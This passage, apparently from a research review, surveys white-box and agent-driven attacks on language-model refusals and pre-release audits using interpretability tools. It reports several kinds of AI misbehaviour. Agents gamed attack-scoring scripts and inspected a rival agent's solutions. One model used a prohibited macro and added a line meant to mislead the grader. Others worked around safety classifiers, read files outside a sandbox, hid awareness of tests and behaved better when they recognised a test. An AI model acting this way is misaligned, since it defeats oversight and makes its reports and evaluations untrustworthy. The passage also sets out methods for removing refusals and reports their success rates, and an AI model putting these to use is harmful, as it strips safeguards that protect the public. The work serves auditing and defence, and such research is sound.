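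Arditi and colleagues compared removing the refusal direction with GCG on 159 harmful requests, using a classifier to judge the replies. On Qwen 7B, the two attacks succeeded about equally often (79.2% and 79.5%), although GCG had to run a new search for every request. On Llama-2 7B, removing the direction succeeded 22.6% of the time and GCG 34.5%. Without Llama's default system prompt, which anyone who runs the model can delete, removing the direction succeeded 79.9% of the time.

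Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later complicated this account in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They compared 11 kinds of refusal and found clearly different directions for them. But adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Removing the safety direction left many refusals of unanswerable or incomplete requests in place, but those refusals matter little to an attacker.

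Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, are harder to control with one direction. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered one such model on 100 harmful requests that it had refused. Steering turned at most 43% of the refusals into compliance when they kept the model's original reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing one direction from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, produced coherent answers to only 4% of refused requests. Removing another stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the output became incoherent. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that refusal has no universal geometry.

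A careless method of judging replies would have counted that 88% as a success. Many earlier studies identified refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Yang and colleagues tested this method on 50 replies that they had labelled by hand, and it recognised only 36% of the refusals. At that rate, it would report an attack success rate of 64% on a model that refused everything. A language model trained to detect unsafe content recognised 84% of the refusals.

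### Adding interpretability to a gradient search

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, March 2025) is the clearest test of what interpretability adds to gradient search. The researchers used knowledge of how a model represents harmful requests to guide the search. They had full white-box access to four open-weight models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and compared their attack with an improved version of GCG on the same models. They filtered out explicit refusals with a word list, used a language model to judge whether the remaining replies were harmful, and checked ambiguous cases by hand.

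| Model | Gradients alone | Gradients and interpretability (best version) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 88% | 82 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 80% | 80 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 84% | 31 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 85% | 95% | 10 points |

The new attack was also faster. Some attacks on the smaller Llama model took 14 seconds, whereas one GCG attempt took about 94 minutes.

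These differences are large, but several details make them hard to interpret. The 53% for Gemma seems to be GCG's success rate with ten attempts per request, since a single attempt succeeded only 20% of the time. The zero for the larger Llama model comes from only 24 attempts. The result for Qwen shows little about interpretability, because targeting randomly chosen components worked about as well as targeting those linked to safety. GCG is also sensitive to its settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap on the Llama models.

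On three of the four models, the best version of the attack relied on quite crude knowledge from a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests. A version aimed at specific attention heads, the kind of component that circuit studies of refusal identify, had a success rate of only 14 to 34% on the Llama and Gemma models, even with several attempts per request. This suggests that a detailed circuit map may currently be less useful to an attacker than a rough boundary between harmful and harmless requests, although Winninger and colleagues call their way of targeting components naive.

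The attack strings rarely worked on other models (Winninger and colleagues report "extremely poor transfer rates"), so an attacker would need white-box access to each target. Many attempts also failed because the string changed the meaning of the request. For example, Llama often answered questions about bombs with cake recipes.

### A safety audit that is also an attack

Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe their study, *Breaking Bad*, as a safety audit. They steered eight open-weight models towards compliance with harmful requests, using two published methods to find the steering directions. They then searched for the steering strength at which each model complied most often. Grok-4, a model from xAI, helped to write the 100 harmful requests in the test set and sorted the replies into refusal, gibberish, redirection and compliance. The table gives the share it classed as compliance.

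| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi4-3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi4-14B | 55% | 0% |

An attacker would have run the same experiment, with the same access, the same goal and the same criteria for counting a reply as a success. For an auditor, the result at the best steering strength is a lower bound on how far the safeguards can fail, while an attacker could use that setting directly. A developer might use the table to choose a more robust model or decide where to strengthen defences. Agarwal and colleagues themselves point out the dual-use risk.

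As an audit, the study provides stronger evidence when it finds a model vulnerable than when it finds one robust. If the researchers had used only Universal Steering, Phi4-3.8B would have looked almost perfectly robust, yet the other method got it to comply with two thirds of the requests. The reverse happened with Phi4-14B. GPT-oss-120B resisted both methods, mostly refusing or producing gibberish at every strength the researchers tried, but a third method might work.

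The positive results also call for some caution. Grok-4 counted as compliance one reply in which a small Qwen model answered a question about counterfeiting with a few vague, repetitive lines. The 94% for GPT-oss-20B is also far above the 4% that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports for the same model. The two studies used different interventions, requests and judges, so both figures could be right, but a single success rate reveals little about a model.

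The study compares the two steering methods only with each other, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on finding the right direction. Steering for purposes unrelated to refusal can also damage safeguards. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering a Qwen model with 14 billion weights towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) suggests that such damage occurs because harmless steering can shift the activations of harmful requests towards those typical of harmless ones.

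*From Stories to Features* (2026) tests a defence that steers models away from features linked to danger while GCG attacks them. It includes the usual control, steering along random directions of the same size. The researchers scored replies from 0 to 1 by how fully they served the harmful request. On Qwen3-8B, steering away from the danger-linked features lowered the average score from 0.527 to 0.079. Random directions lowered it to 0.377, which is a drop about a third as large. On a Llama model, steering away from the features lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, and random directions had almost no effect.

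### What fine-tuning does without interpretability

Anyone who can steer an open-weight model could fine-tune it instead. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored replies with StrongREJECT, which rates how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10% of its original value. Without this limit, one model looked very harmful, but its knowledge score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its answers would have been of little practical use.

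All 21 models failed against at least one attack, each with a worst-case score above 0.74. Five of them had extra training meant to resist tampering, but it gave little protection. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 0.82 on average, and a specialised form of fine-tuning scored 0.84. An attack that alters internal representations while the model is running was comparatively weak on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In smaller tests, fine-tuning also worked on models with 32 and 70 billion weights.

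An attacker who has the weights can therefore gain much of the advantage they offer without understanding the model. Hossain and colleagues did not include removing the refusal direction among their nine attacks, so their results don't show which approach is stronger. Removing the direction may still take fewer resources, since it needs no harmful training examples.

### Agents that improve attack algorithms

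People designed the attacks in the earlier experiments, but in *Claudini* (March 2026) AI agents did most of that work. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 working through a coding tool, received 33 published attack methods, their results and a script that scored new methods under a fixed limit on computation. They then proposed, programmed and tested new versions by themselves. They wrote algorithms that use a target model's gradients to find attack strings, rather than writing the strings directly.

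The researchers first had the agents attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that checks whether a message is safe before another model handles it. The agents developed their methods on one harmful request, and the researchers tested those methods on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful if the safeguard model labelled the request as safe. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of the 40 requests, while the agents' best methods from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. The test did not require any model to give a dangerous answer, so a real attacker would still have to get past the refusals of the model behind the filter.

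The 32.5-point gap amounts to 13 of 40 requests. It may be somewhat too large, because the researchers picked the best version from each run of 100 by its success on the test requests. They picked the best earlier method the same way, but from a smaller pool.

For the other main result, the agents worked on a more abstract task, forcing unrelated models to produce a random sequence of tokens. The researchers then applied the agents' algorithms to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against attacks that place instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). On 50 test cases, the best algorithms made the model produce the attacker's chosen output every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. This comparison is fairer to the older methods because the researchers had tuned them with standard optimisation software.

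The algorithms also succeeded on a model and a task that the agents had never worked on. They still had to run on Meta-SecAlign itself and use its gradients, so a better algorithm does not by itself enable an attack on a closed model.

### What the agents contributed

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas mostly concerned how to restart a search that had stopped making progress. Comparing the agent with the tuning software, which could only adjust settings, gives some idea of how much combining methods helped. On one of the models used for development, the best agent-written method had an error of 0.26 on new targets, compared with 2.45 for the best tuned method. The software ran 100 trials on each of 25 methods, far more trials than the agent ran in total. However, it worked with only one model, while the agent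 worked with three, which may explain part of the difference.

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. In one comparison, they started with only GCG instead of the full library of methods, though they could still use the internet. The lowest error Claude Opus 4.6 reached during development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Without the library, both agents did worse than the simple tuning software did with it, which reached an error of 1.70.

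The results also depended on the agent. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Claude, but GLM-5.1 did worse than the tuning software.

Agents also gamed the score. Late in one run, Claude began to exceed the permitted length of the attack string, search for random starting points that happened to score well, and reuse earlier answers. This greatly improved its score on the development request but did not help on new ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that satisfied the scoring script without improving the search, and the researchers excluded that version. In another run, GPT-5.5 found that a second agent was using the same processors, inspected its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. The process was mostly automatic, but people had to identify which improvements were real.

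### Attacks without access to internals

Agents can also attack models without seeing their internals. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for weaknesses in two coding assistants, each running on three models. The agents had to state why an attack should work before trying it, and they kept explanations that held up repeatedly. The researchers then allowed one attempt on each new case and used the benchmarks' own judges to score the results. The agents' attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods.

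The 14-point difference overstates what the research process added, because the attacking agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the other methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to discover their attacks. Replaying the attacks published with the benchmarks succeeded about 37% of the time, averaged over the same settings, but those attacks had the advantage of being written by people for the specific test cases. The explanations also helped defenders. Repairs based on them lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 points.

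*AutoRISE* (2026) varies the agent's freedom more directly. Against GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, an agent that could only adjust settings did worst, one that could choose from a library did better, and one that could rewrite the whole attack program did best. Rewriting methods also beat tuning them in *Claudini*.

Black-box attacks can reach very high success rates. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff and colleagues had four reasoning models try to jailbreak other models through conversation. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a regularly updated survey, reports an overall success rate of 97.14% for these agents. This shows that some attackers don't need white-box access, but not how much the agents improved on a person or a simple script.

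*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of attacks with and without gradients. The researchers attacked 12 published defences with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human effort. Against one defence, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning, which used no gradients, 98%. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. Search without gradients succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, so gradients were not necessary to defeat this defence. This figure is not comparable with the 100% in *Claudini*, which used a different test.

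### Which experiments separate the three advantages

| Study | Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Removing the refusal direction against GCG | Neither alone, since interpretability replaces gradients |
| Winninger and colleagues | Gradients with and without interpretability | Interpretability, on models of 1 to 3 billion weights |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Two steering methods | None of the three |
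| Hossain and colleagues | Nine kinds of tampering | None of the three, but it shows what fine-tuning achieves |
| *Claudini* | Agent-written against tuned gradient attacks | Agent labour, given gradients and a library |
| Mao and colleagues | Agents against other automated attackers, all without internals | Agent labour, mixed with a change of model |
| *AutoRISE* | The same task with more or less freedom | Agents' freedom to redesign an attack |
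| Nasr and colleagues | Gradients against reinforcement learning on one defence | Gradients, roughly, since the search methods also differ |

The evidence is strongest for agent labour, where three studies with different levels of access all found a benefit. Interpretability has only one direct comparison, which used very small models and a baseline that may have been weak. The advantage of gradients over good black-box methods is uncertain, and it may be small against defences that people can defeat with ordinary text.

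None of these studies measured all three on the same target, so the contributions can't be added up. Interpretability's contribution could shrink once an agent has improved the gradient attack. To find out, researchers could give the same agent the same computing budget and target, then vary only whether it has gradients and whether it has interpretability tools.

### The case for testing defences this way

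*Claudini* argues that automated attack research should be the minimum test for any new defence, and that claims about a defence's robustness are not credible if it fails against an agent that adapts to it. This extends a long-standing security principle of testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

Nasr and colleagues provide the strongest support. For most of the 12 defences they tested, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, usually against fixed collections of old attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

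Surviving an automated attack would still be weak evidence of safety. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a human competition collectively broke every case. The agents in *Claudini* also mostly recombined known methods, so they could miss a weakness that takes a new idea to find. Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation that fails to break a defence does not prove it robust.

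A white-box test may also be stricter than necessary. A defence that fails against an attacker with gradients might still hold against someone who can only send messages to a closed model. The test fits open-weight models much better, because every attacker will have white-box access. Yet *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) notes that Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly did not include attacks that change activations or weights. All 21 models in TamperBench failed, so a developer who runs such a test before releasing weights should expect the model's refusals to fail too, and would do better to ask what the model could do without them.

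## Evidence from released models and pre-release audits

Audits of models meant for release are closer to how internal search would be used in practice than auditing games are, but nobody knows beforehand what they should find. Anthropic has given detailed accounts of two such audits, in which it used NLAs before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model whose system card (the developer's report on its tests) was published in April 2026. In both audits, the NLAs mostly helped to explain odd behaviour that was already visible in the transcripts. They also picked up signs that the models recognised tests without saying so, a finding that is harder to verify.

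### From Russian replies to a data error

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over one such conversation, in which the user mentions vodka and the model replies in Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

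They then counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. Mentions of the eventual reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not mentioning foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to settle on a language before it had any reasonable cue, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated a non-English prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. They later found training data that matched this description.

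That discovery is the best check in the audit, since the faulty data exists whether or not the NLA is reliable. Retraining without the data would test whether it caused the switching. The auditors may not have needed an NLA, however, because this was one of the four cases in which Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In another case, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 when its own working gave 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to examine that hypothesis.

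### An ignored tool result

Behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes disregarded surprising tool outputs. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user would have wrongly assumed that the tool had confirmed the answer.

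The NLA explanations suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used that stored answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had detected the mismatch and had not planned to deceive.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features affect a particular reply. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for 92 that came from the tool's output. This supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's intent. The conclusion that the model did not plan to deceive is based on the earlier explanations not mentioning deception, and an NLA leaves out some of what an activation contains.

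### Reasoning about a grader

During training, Mythos Preview received a programming task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Nothing in its written output explained why, but the NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anyone reading the script could have seen the broken rule, but the motive came only from the NLA explanations and is hard to check.

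The auditors of Mythos Preview also used an SAE. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of their methods, they used gradients to identify the features that influenced the model's actions. The features had labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", though the second label is not evidence that the model feels guilt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for unspoken reasoning about rewards in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation of the formula and made a steering vector from the edit. Steering with this vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did, and every reply was still a number.

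The edit seems to have changed how the model represented the reward, since it did not specify which number to give. This makes it a better causal test than the earlier rhyming experiment, where the edited text contained the word the researchers wanted. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not appear to be reproducible through Anthropic's public service, so the result is weak evidence of how often Opus 4.6 reasons about rewards in ordinary use.

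### How often the explanations are wrong

All of these readings depend on a tool whose output includes made-up details. In the rhyming experiment, for example, the NLA's explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. To measure the problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into separate claims and check each one against the text.

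| Kind of claim | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|
| General theme | 64% |
| Named person, place or work | 28% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% |

If errors were independent, an explanation with three specific details would get all three right only 1.4% of the time (0.24³).

The same check confirmed that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. But explanations of neighbouring tokens are not independent evidence, because the activations have much in common and the same model reads all of them, so it can repeat a mistake.

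The NLA can invent details because a full language model writes its explanations. It may add plausible guesses to what the activation contains, and nobody can trace a given statement back to a particular part of the activation. A linear probe has much less capacity to invent details. The error rates in the table cover only claims about the input text, so claims about what a model suspects could be more or less accurate.

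### Measuring unspoken awareness of tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and expressed no suspicion about the scenario, but an NLA explanation read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

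A single explanation like this could be made up, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often such explanations occur. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had a language model judge whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if the judge flagged at least one explanation. The judge agreed with two researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. The rates below come from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

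| Transcripts | Share with unspoken awareness, by NLA |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary use of Claude's website | Under 1% |

Both of the flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, so a reference to tests was natural. The researchers put the noise level at about 4%. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion more than 5% of the time only in the blackmail test.

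These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If each explanation has a probability f of mentioning a test by mistake, the chance that a transcript is wrongly counted is

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

With f = 0.1% this is 4.9%, and with f = 0.5% it is 22%. A small difference in how test-like the material looks to the NLA could therefore produce a large difference between two rows of the table. The rule can also miss real awareness. If only 1% of a reply's tokens show suspicion, a random sample of 50 will miss them all 61% of the time. This may partly explain why the NLA found less awareness in the blackmail test than the model openly stated. But sampling can't be the whole reason, because even the explanations for tokens right beside those statements did not mention a test.

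Because nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers changed conditions that should make it more or less likely to suspect a test. They compared tests with real use, and also steered the model towards and away from a direction associated with being tested. The NLA measure moved as expected on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone puzzled by a lab result. The measure fell or stayed the same every time, although several differences were within the noise.

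The checks show that the measure tracks something related to tests. They do not fully separate the model's belief that it is being tested from its recognition of a familiar style, because rewriting an exam question also makes it look less like an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions rather than reading it as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

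There is also direct evidence that Opus 4.6 can recognise a test and act on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, during a web research test, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Test awareness in later Claude models

Anthropic continued to use internal tools on its later models. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported signs that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. It also found significant awareness of tests and grading, which the model did not always mention.

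Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 reports the white-box analyses in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The specific incidents in its summary were found by observing the model's behaviour. Monitoring of internal use showed the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. An outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated test environment) to read files outside the sandbox.

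For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic automated the search. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These rates aren't comparable with the NLA rates for Opus 4.6, where a mention of a test was enough to count.

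cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters a good deal for interpreting the audit. If the 43% of transcripts would have looked the same without the awareness, the audit's other results stand. If the model was behaving better because it recognised a test, those results are too favourable.

A small experiment from outside Anthropic suggests that the second possibility is real. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line stating that it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. In this environment, an obvious test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The result also bears on Mythos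 5.2, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. However, peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this single environment because the effect seemed likely to show there. On a separate coding task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

Anthropic could run a similar experiment by intervening on the model's internals. The steering vectors it used on Opus 4.6 suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, so auditors could measure misbehaviour with and without them, using random vectors as a control.

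### What outside assessors examined

Outside evaluators have not always had access to these models' internals. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API, with the model's written reasoning visible. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR again relied on the API and information from Anthropic.

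METR staff have also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Reviewers who work only from the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't establish whether an NLA reading or an SAE label was right.

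Outsiders have trouble checking even benchmark results. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula could not reproduce several of the strongest results, partly because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing software. Checking a benchmark score requires only the model's answers, but reproducing a white-box finding would also require the model's activations and, for an NLA, a second pair of large models trained to read them.

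### Audits without a comparison group

The auditing game had a comparison group of agents without an NLA. The published case studies of Opus 4.6 have no comparison group, such as a second team that investigated the same behaviours with ordinary prompts and a search of the training data, so they cannot show how much the NLA added, even where its reading was right.

Selection is also a problem, because developers tend to publish investigations that produced findings. Four case studies in which an NLA lead proved correct could come from auditors who followed five leads or a hundred. The tool is excellent if they followed five, but if they followed a hundred, it may have taken more time than it saved. To tell which happened, auditors would have to log every lead before checking it and publish the failures too.

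Flaws that the audit missed do not appear in its record, although later incidents can give some idea of them. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment confined to particular contexts may be harder to find than the company expects.

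### Searching open-weight models for backdoors

Backdoors are the clearest example of a flaw that depends on context. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly grew with model size, so the malicious documents make up a smaller share of a larger training set and are harder to spot. They also describe a real case from 2025, when a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards.

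An attacker can make a backdoor very hard to find from outside the model by requiring two triggers in the same prompt. Suppose each trigger appears by chance in one test prompt in 1,000. With a single trigger, 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly activate the backdoor. If the backdoor needs both triggers, and they occur independently, the chance falls to about 1%. This is the main argument for searching the weights and activations, where a trigger may leave traces even if no test prompt contains it. But NLAs may miss a trigger that other white-box methods can detect.

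Banerjee and Aarne consider model auditing of both kinds, black-box and white-box, significantly underdeveloped. For a scanner meant to check large numbers of downloadable models, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose a library holds 10,000 models, of which ten have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors:

| False-alarm rate | Real backdoors flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
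|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | About 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

At the higher rate, someone would have to investigate more than 500 models to find nine. A scanner tested on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models could look excellent and still be impractical here. Its detection rate might also fall if the attacker had first tested the model against the same scanner.

### Missing refusals and missing knowledge

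Use of these methods for attack is also hard to measure. People share open-weight models whose refusals they have removed, which saves later users from having to do it themselves. Counting these models gives only a rough measure of supply, because the same altered model may appear in several file formats and private copies are not counted. Download counts are closer to a measure of use, but they include downloads by researchers and automated systems, and they don't show what anyone asked the model to do. Neither count shows how much white-box search contributed, because ordinary fine-tuning also removes refusals.

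If refusals are this easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

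Removing the refusals therefore doubled the share of tasks Kimi failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would still have a model that passes about four in five. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal erased about a sixth of the new model's gain (9.5 of 57.5 points). Much of hacking is ordinary programming and reasoning about software, which a developer can't filter out without making the model worse at legitimate work. Filtering may help more where the danger depends on specialised facts, as with the models Barez and colleagues describe, whose developers had removed text about biological threats.

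## Whether publishing methods and tools helps attackers or auditors more

Researchers routinely publish methods for searching a model's internals, including attacks that use them. For closed models, publishing probably helps defenders more than attackers, because developers can act on the findings and few attackers can run the tools. A published attack on an open-weight model stays usable as long as people keep copies of the model. But attackers who have the weights can already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so the publication often gives them little new. Secrecy makes most sense for a few specific things, such as the details of a deployed monitor.

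### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 models because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the vendor and then publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied that this practice works because of particular features of software, and listed what to check before applying it to another field.

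Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to make the discovery themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. An original insight is most useful to skilled attackers, while working code also helps people who couldn't have written it.

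How much publication helps defenders depends partly on whether they already knew about the problem, whether an effective fix exists and how quickly the fix spreads. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace whole lock systems, one building at a time.

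Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the argument, sometimes used to defend publication, that another group would soon publish the same result, but they do count the chance that attackers would find it for themselves.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases. Much of their argument concerns misuse that exploits social habits, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People's trust in a familiar voice can't be patched, but a flaw in a model's safeguards is more like a software flaw, so the framework applies to it better than the conclusion does. The framework leaves out benefits other than security, such as faster scientific progress.

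### The same flaw in a closed and an open-weight model

Suppose that 100 people want to exploit a particular flaw over the course of a year. Twenty already know of it, another 30 could use it if someone published it, and the other 50 lack the skill either way. The developer would not notice the flaw that year by itself, but fixes it within a month of hearing about it. Multiplying the number of able attackers by the months in which they can use the flaw gives a rough measure of exposure:

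| What the researchers do | Closed model | Open-weight model run by the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing and tell nobody | 20 × 12 = 240 | 20 × 12 = 240 |
| Publish at once | 50 × 1 = 50 | 50 × 12 = 600 |
| Tell the developer, then publish a month later | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 1 + 50 × 11 = 570 |

For the closed model, even immediate publication cuts exposure by nearly four fifths, and telling the developer first cuts it further. Telling the developer first is called coordinated disclosure, and it is a long-standing practice in software security. Barez and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers also work with the developer to fix a deployed model's flaws before releasing a detailed analysis of them. For the open-weight model, a month's delay makes little difference, because the developer can fix its next model but not the copies that attackers already hold.

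The open-weight figures depend heavily on how many attackers already have an equally good method. If all 50 able attackers have one, exposure is 600 whatever the researchers decide to publish. This is probably close to the truth for refusals, since tampering defeated every open-weight model that Hossain and colleagues tested.

The example overstates the advantage of closed models because it assumes that the fix is complete. A developer can change a closed model or its filters for every user at once. But training against one attack often leaves related attacks working, and adaptive attacks beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Partial fixes can still be valuable, as Mao and colleagues' repairs to coding assistants showed.

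Open-weight models can sometimes be defended against published attacks, because the person running the model isn't always the attacker. A company might build a customer-service agent on an open-weight model, and an outsider might try to hijack it through text that the agent reads. The company can then install a newer version or add a filter, as it would with ordinary software. But each company has to do this itself, and some never will.

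### Where attackers and auditors differ

An attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, which helps automated search. The agents in *Claudini* had a numerical score to improve, and the researchers think testing a model's robustness is well suited to this kind of step-by-step improvement. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such score.

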